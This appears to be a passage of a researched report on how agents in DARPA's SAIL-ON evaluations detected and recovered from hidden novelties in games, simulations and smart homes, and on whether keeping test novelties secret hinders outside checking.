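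The evidence on small statistical changes is thinner. Kejriwal and Thomas give a heavily biased die as an example of a subtle novelty, but they publish no detection rate for it. The number of rolls an agent needs to detect a bias depends mostly on how large the bias is. It takes about 500 rolls if the die lands on six one time in five, but only about 20 if it does so one time in three. Kejriwal and Thomas mention games that last for hundreds of trips around the board, so an agent that counts every roll should notice even the milder bias fairly soon.

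OpenMIND did not yet track how often its actions succeed, which Musliner and colleagues left to future work. In CartPole, the WOW-agent detected only three of 90 relation changes. Its designers suspect that the effects were smaller than its usual prediction errors, but they didn't measure this. No public score from a hidden-novelty test isolates small statistical changes, so it is too early to say that agents routinely missed them.

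Similarly, Thai and colleagues acknowledge that their Monopoly agent doesn't model its opponents' strategies, so it has no explicit way to detect when those strategies change. They call this the biggest area for growth, but don't report how often it caused the agent to miss a novelty. The novelties they describe give players new options, such as loans, rather than changing how opponents use existing ones.

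A change of opponents can affect results even when the rules stay the same. Kejriwal and Thomas found that one of their fixed-strategy players could win less often, on average, when a second copy of it joined the game. But agents in other environments were good at noticing changed behaviour. The WOW-agent detected every change in how the balls moved, and OTACON detected about nine in ten changes to who was in the smart home and what they did. The gap seems to come from one agent's design, and the evidence doesn't show that agents in general miss this kind of novelty.

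Finally, agents routinely missed changes that had no effect on the task, including most of those in CartPole's interaction category and others in Polycraft and the smart homes. These misses lowered the agents' detection scores but did little other harm. Harmless changes escape agents that look for novelty in their own results, as the simple NovPhy detectors did by tracking how many levels the agent passed. An agent that instead compares every property's colour with a list will notice a recoloured Boardwalk immediately, whether or not the colour matters. Some designers also wanted their agents to concentrate on changes that mattered. The abstract of *Coltrane* describes the goal as recognising changes that are "impactful to task accomplishment".

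These causes can overlap, as with the Polycraft walls, which were both harmless and missing from the agent's expectations. This is probably because designers give an agent expectations about the things its plans depend on, so what the agent ignores is more likely to be unimportant.

### The argument that recovery requires detection

Many of the program's researchers assumed that an agent has to notice a novelty before it can recover from it. Muhammad and colleagues write that agents must detect and characterise novelties to accommodate them. Holder and colleagues define open-world AI similarly in their 2025 overview, writing that to regain acceptable performance, "the agent must detect, characterize and accommodate the novelty".

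The assumption also shaped how people planned to score agents. In the military scenario, Chadwick and colleagues take a full point to mean that the agent accurately detected and successfully characterised the novelty. That interpretation doesn't account for an agent that succeeds with the wrong diagnosis, as HYDRA did when it mistook enemy jets for longer-range missiles.

"Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning", a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, puts the abilities in the same order. Its authors include Mayank Kejriwal, who worked on the Monopoly evaluations, and Eric Kildebeck, who worked on the Polycraft ones. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Cohen, 2024), an account from Kejriwal's university, explains that the article divides open-world learning into three levels. A "weak" system can detect unexpected events, a "semi-strong" one can characterise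 them, and a "strong" one can adapt to them in real time. An agent that adapts well but never reports a change doesn't fit any of these levels.

The argument behind the assumption can be set out like this:

1. A novelty makes the agent perform worse.
2. To recover, the agent must revise its model of the task.
3. To revise its model, the agent must detect the novelty.
4. Therefore, to recover from a novelty, the agent must detect it.

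The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but the evaluations contain exceptions to each.

The first premise is true by definition for Holder and colleagues, who count only changes that degrade performance. It is false for many of the novelties that evaluators used. Peng and colleagues found that their agent's win rate didn't always fall when it missed a novelty, so in some cases it had no lost performance to recover. The premise is much more likely to hold in Singh and colleagues' terminal tasks, where at most 2.7% of attempts succeeded while bypassing the change.

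The second premise leaves out agents that change their behaviour without changing their beliefs. Musliner and colleagues suggest that some random behaviour would get an agent past certain obstacles, such as the one in an Angry Birds level they call "awning". An agent that repeats the same shot will keep hitting the obstacle, but varying its shots may eventually get a bird past it. HYDRA more deliberately changed the order of its targets in Angry Birds, which helped even though it hadn't identified why the old order failed.

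Resilient agents are a different exception. Holder and colleagues report that some agents coped with novelty because their approach didn't depend on its details. A resilient agent doesn't recover, since its performance never fell. But reaction performance compares an agent with the baseline, not with its own earlier results, so a resilient agent can get the same score as one that recovered.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what "detect" means. In SAIL-ON's scoring, an agent detects a novelty if it reports one after the change and never before it. But an agent can revise its model without reporting a novelty, as long as new information reaches the model. The 2021 Arizona State and Tufts agent read some of the board's current values directly from the game and put them into its formula, whether or not it had reported a novelty. In the smart-home test, the evaluators' comparison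 classifier had no detector and retrained after every day, yet it did at least as well as OTACON on most novelties. However, it had the advantage of receiving labels from the start.

Other agents did have to detect a novelty before they could learn from it. Peng and colleagues designed their agent to keep its strategy fixed until it detected a change, so it learned nothing from a novelty it missed. OTACON couldn't get labels until it reported novelty. This requirement came from the design of the agent or the test. A designer who expects many missed novelties could instead let the agent learn continuously, though the agent may then also learn from a run of bad luck.

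### The organisers' conclusions and the evidence against them

The organisers, Holder and colleagues, concluded from all three major evaluations that how well agents reacted to novelty didn't directly depend on how accurately they detected it, and that agents could cope through a mix of adaptability and resilience. Agents therefore had to divide limited resources between detecting a change and dealing with it, and between exploring for novelty and using what they had found. The organisers also concluded that characterising a novelty didn't significantly improve an agent's ability to adapt.

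These lessons were published without the scores behind them, so readers can't tell how strong the relationship was or whether it differed between agents. Even if performance doesn't *directly* depend on *accurate* detection, as the lessons claim, detection could still be very useful for some novelties.

Tests that switch off an agent's ability to handle novelty suggest that it is useful. The 2023 Monopoly agent won 7 to 17 percentage points more games with its novelty handler than without it. Coltrane gained about six points in an earlier Monopoly comparison, mostly from two novelties. The agents' designers ran both tests. In the 2023 test they removed detection, characterisation and adaptation together, so the result does not show how much each part contributed.

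Both findings can be true because the organisers and the designers tested different things. The organisers tested whether accurate detection was correlated with good performance across the program, while the designers tested whether one agent did worse without its handler. A comparison across novelties can miss a real benefit of detection if agents are better at detecting the ones that harm performance.

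Suppose an agent faces 100 novelties, of which 30 are harmful and 70 harmless. It wins 80% of games after a harmless novelty, whether or not it notices. After a harmful one, it wins 70% if it detects the change and 50% if it doesn't. Harmful changes are easier to notice, so it detects 24 of the 30, but only 14 of the 70 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they give the following result:

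| | Harmful novelties | Harmless novelties | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 24 (70% of games won) | 14 (80% won) | 74% |
| Missed | 6 (50% won) | 56 (80% won) | 77% |

The agent seems to do slightly better when it misses a novelty, even though detecting a harmful one always adds 20 points. The WOW-agent's real results have the same pattern. It kept the pole up 32% to 83% of the time after the changes it always detected, and 85% to 90% of the time after those it nearly always missed. These figures don't show that detecting the changes made it drop the pole.

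The scoring rule may further weaken the relationship between detection and recovery. A trial with one early false alarm counts as a failed detection even if the agent then adapts perfectly. If an agent reads a new board layout without reporting it, the trial also counts as a failed detection, even though the agent recovers well.

#### Why characterisation may have helped so little

The conclusion about characterisation is harder to reconcile with other evidence. When Singh and colleagues told language models exactly what had changed, every model recovered between 59% and 82% of the performance it had lost.

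One possible explanation is that SAIL-ON agents produced a less useful kind of description. In the final phase, DARPA expected them to describe each novelty using the program's eight types, in a language agreed with the evaluators. A Monopoly agent can update its calculations if it knows that the jail fine is now $23, but not if it knows only that an "interaction" has changed. Holder and colleagues don't say how detailed the agents' descriptions were, so this is a guess.

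Another explanation is that an agent can carry out the steps of diagnosis and still get the diagnosis wrong. Singh and colleagues raised a small model's success rate on changed tasks to 38% by having it label its actions. They then tried adding rewards for particular patterns of these actions. Two of the reward schemes raised the rate by less than one percentage point, and a third, called "diagnosed exploration", lowered it to 25%. The rewards changed how the model behaved, but more of the rewarded behaviour didn't reliably lead to more solved tasks.

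### When a missed novelty still matters

An agent that misses a novelty can keep winning but still lose an opportunity. Kejriwal and Thomas explain how adding dice to Monopoly changes which properties are worth owning. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next. With three dice, the lowest possible roll is 3, so the player can't land there next. For Oriental Avenue and Connecticut Avenue, which are three squares apart, the chance falls from 1 in 18 to 1 in 216. Other players are therefore less likely to pay rent twice in a row to the owner of a color set, but owning all four railroads remains lucrative.

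An agent that doesn't notice the third die may keep overpaying for colour sets. It could still win most of its games, because its opponents have fixed strategies and make the same mistake. Comparing it with the baseline agent won't reveal the loss either, because the baseline doesn't adapt. To measure the loss, evaluators would need to compare it with an agent that knows about the change and exploits it. Trials in which they announced the novelty allowed part of this comparison.

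A missed change can also be harmless until the agent is in trouble. The Monopoly agent that never sells a hotel while it is winning finds out that the sale price has fallen only when it needs the money to avoid bankruptcy. Many actions are rarely used because they are for emergencies, when a surprise is most harmful. If the agent seldom gets into difficulty, the problem may barely affect its average over 100 games, but it would matter a great deal to an operator who relies on a machine's emergency procedures.

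In recognition tasks, a miss can matter even when the agent's accuracy on familiar classes is unaffected. Holder and colleagues give the example of a new disease appearing in medical images. A classifier trained only on the old diseases will label the new disease as one of them. If the new disease is rare, overall accuracy will hardly change, but the patients who have it will get the wrong diagnosis.

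Sometimes the most useful thing an agent can provide is a warning. Chadwick and colleagues planned to give half a point to an agent that understood a novelty only well enough to justify aborting its mission. Such an agent doesn't destroy the target, but it brings the aircraft home and gives its commanders a reason to reconsider the plan. An agent that got through by luck or resilience might destroy the target without warning them, so they could send the next aircraft, with a different agent or a human pilot, into the same danger.

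So a task performance score alone isn't enough to judge an agent that works with people. A resilient agent with no novelty detector may be a sensible choice for playing Monopoly. But in a hospital or an aircraft, other people may need to know that conditions have changed, even if the agent can manage without knowing.

### Secret novelties and outside checking

Outsiders could more easily judge which misses mattered if they could examine the novelties. Holder and colleagues accept that hiding the novelties, and the methods for generating them, makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results, but they argue that this separation "is essential to build open-world agents".

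The reply is convincing while an evaluation is running, because designers who know the novelties will prepare for them, even unintentionally. Kejriwal told Cohen that researchers build systems to suit a familiar benchmark "whether you know it or not". The *Nature Machine Intelligence* article proposes that one team build an AI system and another test it, without revealing the tests in advance. According to Cohen, Kejriwal thinks existing practices of this kind, including DARPA's, are neither widespread nor stringent enough. He wants conferences, reviewers and funding agencies such as the US National Science Foundation to start requiring such testing.

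USC published its Monopoly simulator and an example novelty generator, but kept a separate generator for evaluations private. Outside researchers can therefore repeat the procedure with their own novelties. They can't check a particular published score or determine whether a novelty graded "hard" was really hard.

Some of what is missing from the record could have been published without telling designers anything about the novelties. Kejriwal and Thomas say that the evaluators always reported standard errors and statistical significance when they briefed the teams. Yet the results table in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* gives neither, and it omits the number of trials. With those figures, readers could have judged which differences were likely to be chance.

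Kejriwal compares the proposed evaluations to clinical trials, and the comparison also suggests that secrecy should be temporary. A clinical trial is blind while it runs, but the researchers are expected to say afterwards what each group received. Evaluators could likewise publish each set of novelties once they have finished using it. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the files before the test, so that outsiders could later confirm that nobody had altered them.

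Once novelties are released, designers can train on them, and evaluators must invent new ones. That is a good reason to keep them secret while a program still has evaluations to run, but a much weaker one after the last evaluation, unless somebody plans to reuse them. UT Dallas has published hundreds of Polycraft scenarios, so at least one evaluation team accepted this drawback.

Permanent secrecy also makes it harder to learn from failures. Musliner and colleagues list "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" among their lessons, and a designer can't always answer that question without knowing what the evaluators changed. Similarly, Peng and colleagues could see that some of the novelties their agent missed hadn't reduced its win rate, but they couldn't tell whether it had ignored a trivial change or overlooked a way to win more often.
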